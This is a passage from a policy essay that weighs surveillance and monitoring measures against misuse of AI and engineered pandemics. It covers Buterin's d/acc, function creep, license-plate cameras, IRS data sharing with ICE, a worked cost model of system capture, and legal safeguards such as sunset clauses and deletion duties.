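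Extra key holders also cause delays, and a lost share can make the data unreadable. If any three of five holders can unlock the data, it stays readable after two shares are lost, but three dishonest holders could also unlock it together.

SecureDNA already splits its key among several servers, but Sherman and colleagues point out that one foundation generates the key, issues the system's basic certificates and releases its software. The split therefore protects mainly against a hacked or dishonest server, not against the foundation. An AI company would have a similar advantage over its fellow key holders, because its model has to process a conversation in readable form before anyone encrypts it. Split keys could therefore protect an archive but not a live chat.

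### Defense without a central watcher

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has made the best-known case for replacing surveillance with other defenses. He calls his program d/acc, short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. In *d/acc* (2025), he proposes speeding up technologies that favor defenders over attackers, as long as they do not hand more power to central authorities. His examples include clean indoor air, vaccines that anyone can inspect and make, and more secure software.

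Buterin thinks easy defense and distributed power support each other. Where attacking is easier than defending, people face either constant danger or a protector who takes charge and never leaves. He quotes Bostrom's freedom tag as an extreme example of central control, and objects that "the center is often itself the source of risk." Using COVID-19 as evidence, he argues that government-funded research may have caused the pandemic, that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and that compulsory measures produced a lasting backlash. The pandemic's origin remains disputed, but his argument does not depend on it, since the other two examples also concern mistakes by central authorities.

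He illustrates the alternative with a story set in 2042. A dangerous new virus appears, but most buildings already filter their air, and pocket testers warn people when the virus is present. About 60 percent of people respond by wearing a mask or, if they test positive, staying home, and the outbreak dies out.

A simple model shows why clean air matters so much in this story. Let *R* be the number of people each patient infects without any protection, *a* the share of infections that clean air prevents, *c* the share of people who follow the advice, and *e* the share of their remaining infections that this prevents. The outbreak shrinks if

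R × (1 − a) × (1 − c × e) < 1.

Suppose *R* is 3, clean air halves transmission and 60 percent of people follow the advice. To stop the outbreak from growing, their precautions then have to prevent at least 56 percent of the infections these people would still cause. Without clean air, the outbreak would keep growing even if the precautions worked perfectly, because *R* would be 3 × 0.4, or 1.2. The halving is only illustrative, since Buterin does not give a figure for air cleaning.

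#### The monitoring that Buterin keeps

Buterin's plan still includes some monitoring, and the most intrusive part is the analysis of social media. In his story, this analysis and wastewater testing had caught two earlier outbreaks. Thousands of people also share readings from their air testers, with zero-knowledge proofs and other privacy tools to prevent misuse.

He also considers a control on the chips that run AI. Critics had told him that superintelligent AI might arrive within about six years, too soon for better defenses to spread. He replied that he would first make people legally liable for the harm their AI causes. He would consider extending liability to owners of equipment that an AI hacks, to give them a reason to secure it.

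If that were not enough, he would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. One version would make industrial AI chips stop unless three international bodies, at least one without military ties, all signed an approval every week. The approval would cover every chip or none, so officials could not use it to disable one newspaper's computers, as they could with separate licenses. Ordinary laptops would be exempt.

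The plan needs very little data about individuals, but it still concentrates power. Any one of the three bodies could stop the world's industrial AI by refusing to sign, whereas an archive that takes three key holders to unlock protects people from a single abusive official. The system would also be in place for years before anyone used it, which creates the risk of turnkey totalitarianism that Bostrom accepted. Buterin argues that an unused pause would do developers little harm. He sees a pause only as a way to gain time, since a laptop may be able to do in five years what takes a supercomputer today.

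### Can the limits last?

EDRi warns that a government could revoke the promise of private age checks "overnight." Belgium is already considering requiring people to give their legal identity to use social media, and Austria is considering the same for video platforms. A software update could make the same change. A future administration could also revise the American DNA policy.

Privacy technology still limits the damage. As with contact tracing, officials cannot obtain names that nobody collected, so a new law would affect only later transactions. People may also notice when an app starts asking for their names, provided outsiders can inspect it. They cannot always do so; Denmark's age-check app, for example, contains proprietary code even in the part that runs on the user's phone.

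The effect on privacy also depends on what the credential replaces. It clearly improves privacy for someone who would otherwise have to photograph their passport. But if it makes age checks so cheap and acceptable that thousands of open websites adopt them, people will have to prove their age much more often. EDRi fears this outcome and does not want governments to build the system.

#### Issuers as gatekeepers

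A person who cannot get a credential may lose access to every service that requires one. EFF warns that an authoritarian government could press an issuer to cut someone off. The European Commission (2026) plans to set criteria for organizations that provide proofs of age, so it will influence which organizations can issue them.

EFF also argues that issuers could track each use of a credential. AVPA, a trade association for age-check companies, replies that a well-designed system can prevent this and that zero-knowledge proofs do not require a single issuer. AVPA is right about the mathematics, but EFF mostly worries about how governments will build the systems.

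Having several issuers would make it harder to exclude someone, because a person refused by one could go to another. This works well for proof of age but less well for bans, since a banned person with credentials from five issuers could return four times. The issuers could prevent this by comparing their records, but that would recreate the central register.

Governments will soon have to make these choices. Each EU country is supposed to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. As of May, three had applied for official approval, according to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, from Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA).

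### Where passive protection falls short

IFP sees vaccines and protective equipment as the long-term answer to engineered pandemics, but developing and distributing them will take years even with AI's help. The COVID-19 vaccine rollout was the fastest in history, yet low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate supplies. IFP therefore wants to use DNA screening as a stopgap until better defenses are ready.

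This is a good reason to do both, but monitoring can be slow too. The new American DNA policy came 15 months after its deadline and will not take full effect until October 2027. Some passive protection is quicker, since a hospital can install an existing software patch within hours. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers DNA screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital readiness. Both would also help against a natural pandemic.

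Passive protection is weakest against threats to particular people. Filtered air protects everyone in a room from a virus, but no comparable measure would have protected the Tumbler Ridge attacker's family at home. Fixing software flaws does not stop a criminal from persuading a pensioner to transfer her savings. In such cases somebody has to notice the attacker or warn the victim.

A supporter of d/acc can reply that this requires attention to a suspect, not surveillance of everyone. Relatives, teachers and bank staff often notice a danger, and police can then investigate with a warrant. This reply is persuasive when someone close to the attacker sees the signs, but less so when the attacker confides only in a chatbot, because the company that runs it may then be the only one able to report the danger.

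## When does a monitoring measure deserve to be called low-regret?

A low-regret measure does little harm if the threat it guards against never appears. Monitoring often seems to meet that test because planners count only the price of sensors and staff. They should also count the chance that someone will one day turn the system on the public, and the years it might take to stop them. A measure that officials can shut down quickly may be worth having even if the same measure would do more harm than good if it were permanent.

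### Why monitoring persists and spreads

Collecting data is usually the expensive part, and using it again costs almost nothing. A town that has bought cameras to find stolen cars can also use them to look for people with unpaid fines. Detectives build their routines around the system, and the company that sells it works to keep the contract. An official who removes it also takes a personal risk, because reporters will ask who switched it off if a murderer escapes the next month, while hardly anyone notices if a useless system stays.

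*The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data system properly does. Each step looks small, so nobody holds the debate that the combined change would deserve. Function creep is narrower than mission creep, which also covers open changes such as the extension of Section 702 to drug trafficking.

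An essay from the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, argues that the ability to take on new functions is a core feature of these systems, so people should expect function creep rather than treat it as an exception. If that is right, a planner should count the harm from later uses from the beginning.

The economist Robert Higgs described a similar pattern for government as a whole in his 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan*. According to a summary from the Independent Institute, he argued that a series of national crises wore down the barriers to government growth and left legacies that outlasted each crisis. This is called the "ratchet effect," after the tool that turns in only one direction. The effect is only partial. Econlib's *Government Growth* notes that the United States reversed much of its wartime government expansion when the world wars ended. New York City's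 rent controls, which date from the Second World War, were among the measures that remained.

Posner and Vermeule (2003), in *Accommodating Emergencies*, reply that the ratchet theory lacks a mechanism, because it doesn't explain why legislators who can expand a power in a crisis can't cut it back afterwards. Posner and Vermeule think long-term changes in technology and population explain the growth of presidential power better than emergencies do, and they point out that individual rights may have grown too. They also doubt that a lasting change is necessarily bad. In a later reply to a critic, they suggest that the attacks of 11 September 2001 showed that better security could save thousands of lives instead of hundreds. Public support for new powers may therefore have been a sensible recalculation.

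Easy reuse of data, dependence and fear of blame explain much of why surveillance is hard to remove. The objection is still useful because it implies that a system should be easier to remove where these pressures are weak. The COVID-19 apps that closed on schedule fit this prediction, since few agencies relied on them and they held little old data to reuse, but license-plate cameras are a harder test of it.

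### License-plate cameras

An automated license-plate reader photographs passing cars and records the plate, time and place. American police have used such cameras since 1998, according to *EFF's State Legislative Agenda to End ALPR Mass Surveillance* (Schwartz and Alajaji, 2026). The company Flock Safety made them much more powerful by linking them, so that police in one town can search data from cameras in many others.

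The uses of Flock's cameras have expanded. Research by civil rights groups found that police around New York State had searched Flock's database on behalf of ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency (Quinlan, *New York police agencies are searching Flock data to aid immigration enforcement*, 2026). A resident who supported cameras to catch car thieves may never have agreed to that. A privacy advocate quoted in TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) says police can now search the cameras for people and keywords as well as plates, and that the Border Patrol uses AI to look for "suspicious" driving patterns in plate data.

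Yet many places have removed the cameras, which a simple ratchet theory would not predict. Secure Justice, a group that opposes mass surveillance, counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock between 2021 and late August 2026, 90 of them that August. Los Angeles police dropped it in July. Curl's *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide* (2026) links the wider backlash to fears that immigration officials could see the data. In November, San Diego's council voted unanimously to shut off its cameras, according to *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026) by the campaign site DeFlock The USA.

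The count somewhat overstates the retreat. Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* includes suspensions, and it dates each case by the vote or announcement, not by when the cameras were shut off. Cameras can stay up after that date. *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer* (Hughes, 2026) reports that some police departments have unplugged or removed cameras themselves after Flock ignored requests to take them down. Flock told TechSpot that new city contracts had outpaced non-renewals by about ten to one in 2026, and that more than 5,000 communities used its products. The 214 departures equal only about 4 percent of that total.

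A city can also replace Flock with another supplier, since other companies sell similar equipment (Centers, 2026, *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay*). But Tempe, Arizona, switched off all 33 of its cameras in August and decided not to replace them.

Both theories are therefore partly right. The network appears to be growing overall, but individual towns can leave it. When a contract comes up for renewal, the council has to vote again, much as Congress does when a law has a sunset clause. The cameras are also visible to the public, and a politician can gain credit for removing them once voters are angry about them.

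### Pooled federal records

Towns can cancel a camera contract, but most working Americans have to give their address and income to the IRS, the federal tax agency. They gave this information so that the IRS could collect taxes, but in 2025 the Department of Homeland Security wanted to use it to find people to deport.

In *The IRS Is Building a Vast System*, Asher-Schapiro (2025) describes plans to automate the sharing of tax records between the two agencies. The IRS's top lawyer, Andrew De Mello, refused a request for more than 7 million home addresses because he thought it was unlawful. Two days later, the administration pushed him out of the job. An IRS engineer who had seen the plans warned that the system would probably supply some wrong addresses, leading officers to target the wrong people.

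The IRS later gave ICE about 47,000 taxpayers' addresses, according to a Reuters story that Mark (2026) reposted in *US Appeal Court rules that the IRS "unlawfully" shared 47,000 taxpayers' addresses*. In September 2026 an appeals court upheld an order against further sharing. Law360's *DC Circ. Affirms Injunction Against IRS-ICE Data Sharing* reports that the court found the arrangement likely illegal, though the ruling was preliminary.

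Something similar has happened with other agencies' records. An executive order of March 2026 told federal agencies to compile lists of adult citizens for each state's election officials. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's lawsuit, *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), alleges that DHS, the Social Security Administration and the State Department planned to disclose data on hundreds of millions of Americans through a new online portal, and that no law allows this.

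Courts have ruled differently on such plans. One ruled against DHS's expanded citizenship database, and in September the administration asked the Supreme Court to restore it before the midterm elections, according to Law360's *DHS Asks Justices To Revive Voter Citizenship Database*. In New York, a judge declined to stop the health department from sharing aid recipients' data with DHS and other agencies because the nonprofits that sued had not shown that recipients faced irreparable harm, according to Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*. That is a normal legal test, but it suits pooled data badly because the harm may come years later, when a new official finds a use for the records and several agencies may already have copies.

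These records show how quickly officials can combine databases that had been separate for decades once they have a reason to. That makes them relevant to a system built to stop AI misuse, although none of them came from one.

### A worked example

A small calculation with invented numbers can show why it matters so much how easily a measure can be removed. One unit stands for any fixed amount of harm.

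Suppose a monitoring system prevents 10 units of harm a year. It costs 2 units to run and 3 in liberty, for example because some people stop asking lawful questions. That leaves a benefit of 5. But every year there is a 2 percent chance of capture, which means that someone gains control of the system and uses it against the public. Capture does 50 units of harm for each year it lasts. The yearly net benefit is then

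net = 10 − 2 − 3 − (0.02 × 50 × years of capture).

If a court or a new government ends the capture within a year, the last term is 1 and the net benefit is +4. If the capture lasts 20 years, the last term is 20 and the net benefit is −15, even though the sensors, the staff and the chance of abuse are the same.

The formula assigns the full expected harm from any capture to the year in which the capture begins. It doesn't discount future harm, and it assumes that the system keeps preventing attacks after it is captured. A 2 percent yearly chance of capture adds up to about a one in three chance over 20 years.

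A more dangerous threat makes the system more valuable:

| Harm prevented per year | Net if capture lasts 1 year | Net if it lasts 5 years | Net if it lasts 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the threat never comes) | −6 | −10 | −25 |
| 10 | +4 | 0 | −15 |
| 25 | +19 | +15 | 0 |
| 50 | +44 | +40 | +25 |

A catastrophe that would do 100,000 units of harm and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year has an expected loss of 100 units a year. A system that prevents a tenth of that risk is still not worth a 20-year capture. One that prevents a quarter breaks even, and one that prevents half is well worth building. A catastrophic threat can therefore reverse the answer, but only if the system would prevent a substantial share of the risk.

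The top row shows what "low-regret" requires. A system that prevents 50 units a year is worth building even if a capture would last 20 years, but it loses 25 units a year if the threat never comes. Building it may be justified, but its supporters should defend it as a gamble rather than call it low-regret.

Nobody can measure liberty and lives in the same unit, or knows the chance of capture, but the calculation still shows how sure a planner needs to be. If the system prevents 10 units of harm, it breaks even at a 10 percent yearly chance of capture when capture lasts one year, and at 0.5 percent, or 1 in 200, when capture lasts 20 years. Few people could honestly claim to know that the risk is below 1 in 200 for a system nobody has built yet.

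### What waiting is worth

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines a similar problem with land. A government that leaves a valley wild can still build a dam there later, but it can't get the valley back after flooding it. Waiting therefore has a value, called quasi-option value, that an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits misses. The OECD describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain and there is a chance to learn more.

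Return to the system that prevents 10 units a year. Suppose officials see a 90 percent chance that courts would end any capture within a year, and a 10 percent chance that it would last 20 years. A court case that finishes next year will show which is true. Over ten years, the officials can expect the following:

- Building now, with no way to remove the system, yields 10 × (0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 15) = 21 units.
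- Waiting a year, and then building only if the ruling is reassuring, yields 9 × 0.9 × 4 = 32.4 units.
- Building now, and removing the system if the ruling is bad, yields 2.1 units in the first year and 32.4 afterwards, or 34.5 in total.

Waiting is better than building a permanent system, even though the permanent system has a positive expected value. A system that officials can remove in practice is better still, because it also protects people in the first year. In this example, the ability to remove it is worth 13.5 units, the difference between the first option and the last.

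Delay does harm too, and the harm grows with the threat. If the system prevented more than 16 units a year, building even the permanent version at once would be better than waiting. At 50 units a year, the system is worth having whatever the court decides, so waiting for the ruling only loses a year of protection. Such systems also take years to build, as Bostrom points out, so a country that waits a year for information may then need several more to act on it.

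A surveillance system may be irreversible, but a government's decision to wait may be too, because deaths in a pandemic can't be undone. Arrow and Fisher's argument is a reason to keep options open, which sometimes means acting early.

Arrow and Fisher's result also depends on how people learn. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that they assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. The court case fits that assumption, but a scanner's false positive rate doesn't, because officials can learn it only by running the scanner. For such questions, officials will learn more from a small trial with a fixed end date than from waiting, and the trial puts fewer people at risk than a national system would.

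### Questions for a planner

Each term in the calculation suggests something to ask before anyone calls a measure low-regret:

1. What would it prevent if nobody ever misused AI? A measure whose everyday benefits exceed all its costs, including the risk of capture, is no-regret. One whose everyday benefits nearly cover them is low-regret.
2. What could the worst plausible operator do with it? The answer depends on whom the system can identify and whom it can shut out, whatever its present owners intend.
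3. Who could switch it off, and who would object? A system that banks, police and hospitals all use will probably outlast several governments.
4. Could officials remove the copies as well as the original? Closing a database achieves little if five agencies have already downloaded it.
5. What will they know in a year that they don't know now, and could a small trial tell them sooner?
6. How much harm might happen in the meantime?
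7. Could a measure that reveals less about people prevent most of the same harm?

A planner who can't answer the second and third questions doesn't yet know what harm the measure could do, so the low price of the equipment is no evidence that the measure is low-regret.

### Do legal safeguards work?

Safeguards can change the answers by making capture less likely, less harmful or shorter. The evidence on them is mixed, and it comes from individual cases because nobody has run a controlled comparison.

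#### Sunset clauses

Sunset clauses have the best record of forcing a decision, as they did with the bulk phone records program, but Israel renewed its phone tracking almost automatically.

The example shows how reliable a sunset clause has to be. Suppose the law expires every five years and a capture is equally likely to begin at any point. If legislators always ended a captured system at the next deadline, a capture would last 2.5 years on average, and the system that prevents 10 units a year would have a net benefit of +2.5. If they ended it at only half of the deadlines, a capture would last 7.5 years on average and the net benefit would be −2.5. They would have to end it at two deadlines out of three to break even. That would be hard to achieve, because whoever has captured the system may also influence the legislature.

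#### Purpose limits

The IRS case shows both the strength and the weakness of a purpose limit. After Watergate revealed in the 1970s that officials had used tax data to harass the administration's enemies, Congress banned the IRS from sharing tax returns with other agencies except under strict conditions. Fifty years later, that law gave the challengers a case they could win.

Legal limits did not prevent the IRS's first transfers of taxpayer data to ICE. A judge found in February 2026 that the IRS had broken the tax code about 42,695 times, according to a Courthouse News report quoted in lamplighter's forum post *DC Circuit Rules IRS Data Sharing Plan with ICE Unlawful* (2026). Some of ICE's requests reportedly had random numbers in place of a ZIP code, and the IRS answered them anyway. A court order can block further transfers, but it can't make officers forget the addresses they have already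 seen.

Limits on license plate data are newer and patchier. At least 28 states have laws that expressly cover plate readers, according to State of Surveillance's *License Plate Reader Laws by State (2026)* (2026). It is less clear that these laws are enforced. Vasek (2026), in *Will California investigate Chico police license plate data sharing?*, had to ask the state attorney general's office whether police in one city might face scrutiny for sharing plate data outside California. An unenforced limit may even do harm by reassuring people enough to accept a system they would otherwise have opposed.

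#### Independent audits

Audits can expose a program that does not work or that nobody has tested, as they did with the bulk phone records program and EINSTEIN, but the auditors in those cases could not order a change.

How well an audit works also depends on who can dismiss the auditor. De Mello was an internal check on the IRS and lost his position within two days of saying no. An outside official with a separate mandate is harder to remove. For example, Arizona's elected attorney general has begun her own review of license-plate readers, according to her office's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Review of Automated License Plate Readers’ Impact*. Private groups can do some of this work too, as when they exposed the searches for ICE in New York, but only if they can get the records.

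#### Deletion duties

Deleting data limits what a future operator can learn. In August 2026 Flock announced that it would keep plate data for seven days and introduce new audit controls (*Flock Safety Unveils New Privacy, Audit Controls for ALPR System*, 2026). Civil liberties groups in New York want a 48-hour limit for police (Campbell, 2026, *NY civil liberties groups push for 48-hour limit*). A car that passes four cameras a day leaves 120 sightings in a 30-day archive, 28 in a seven-day archive and 8 in a 48-hour one. The 48-hour archive might still help police find a car stolen that morning, but it would show little about where the owner worships or which doctor she visits.

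With shorter storage, data may already be deleted when police learn of a crime weeks later. An AI company would face the same problem if it deleted conversations before anyone noticed that a user had been planning an attack over several months.

In the worked example, suppose deletion reduced the harm of a capture from 50 units a year to 10. Even a 20-year capture would then do only 4 units of expected harm, and the net benefit would rise from −15 to +1. Deletion also depends less on the goodwill of later officials. A court can order a company to stop deleting, as one did with OpenAI's chats, but nobody can recover records after the company has erased every copy.
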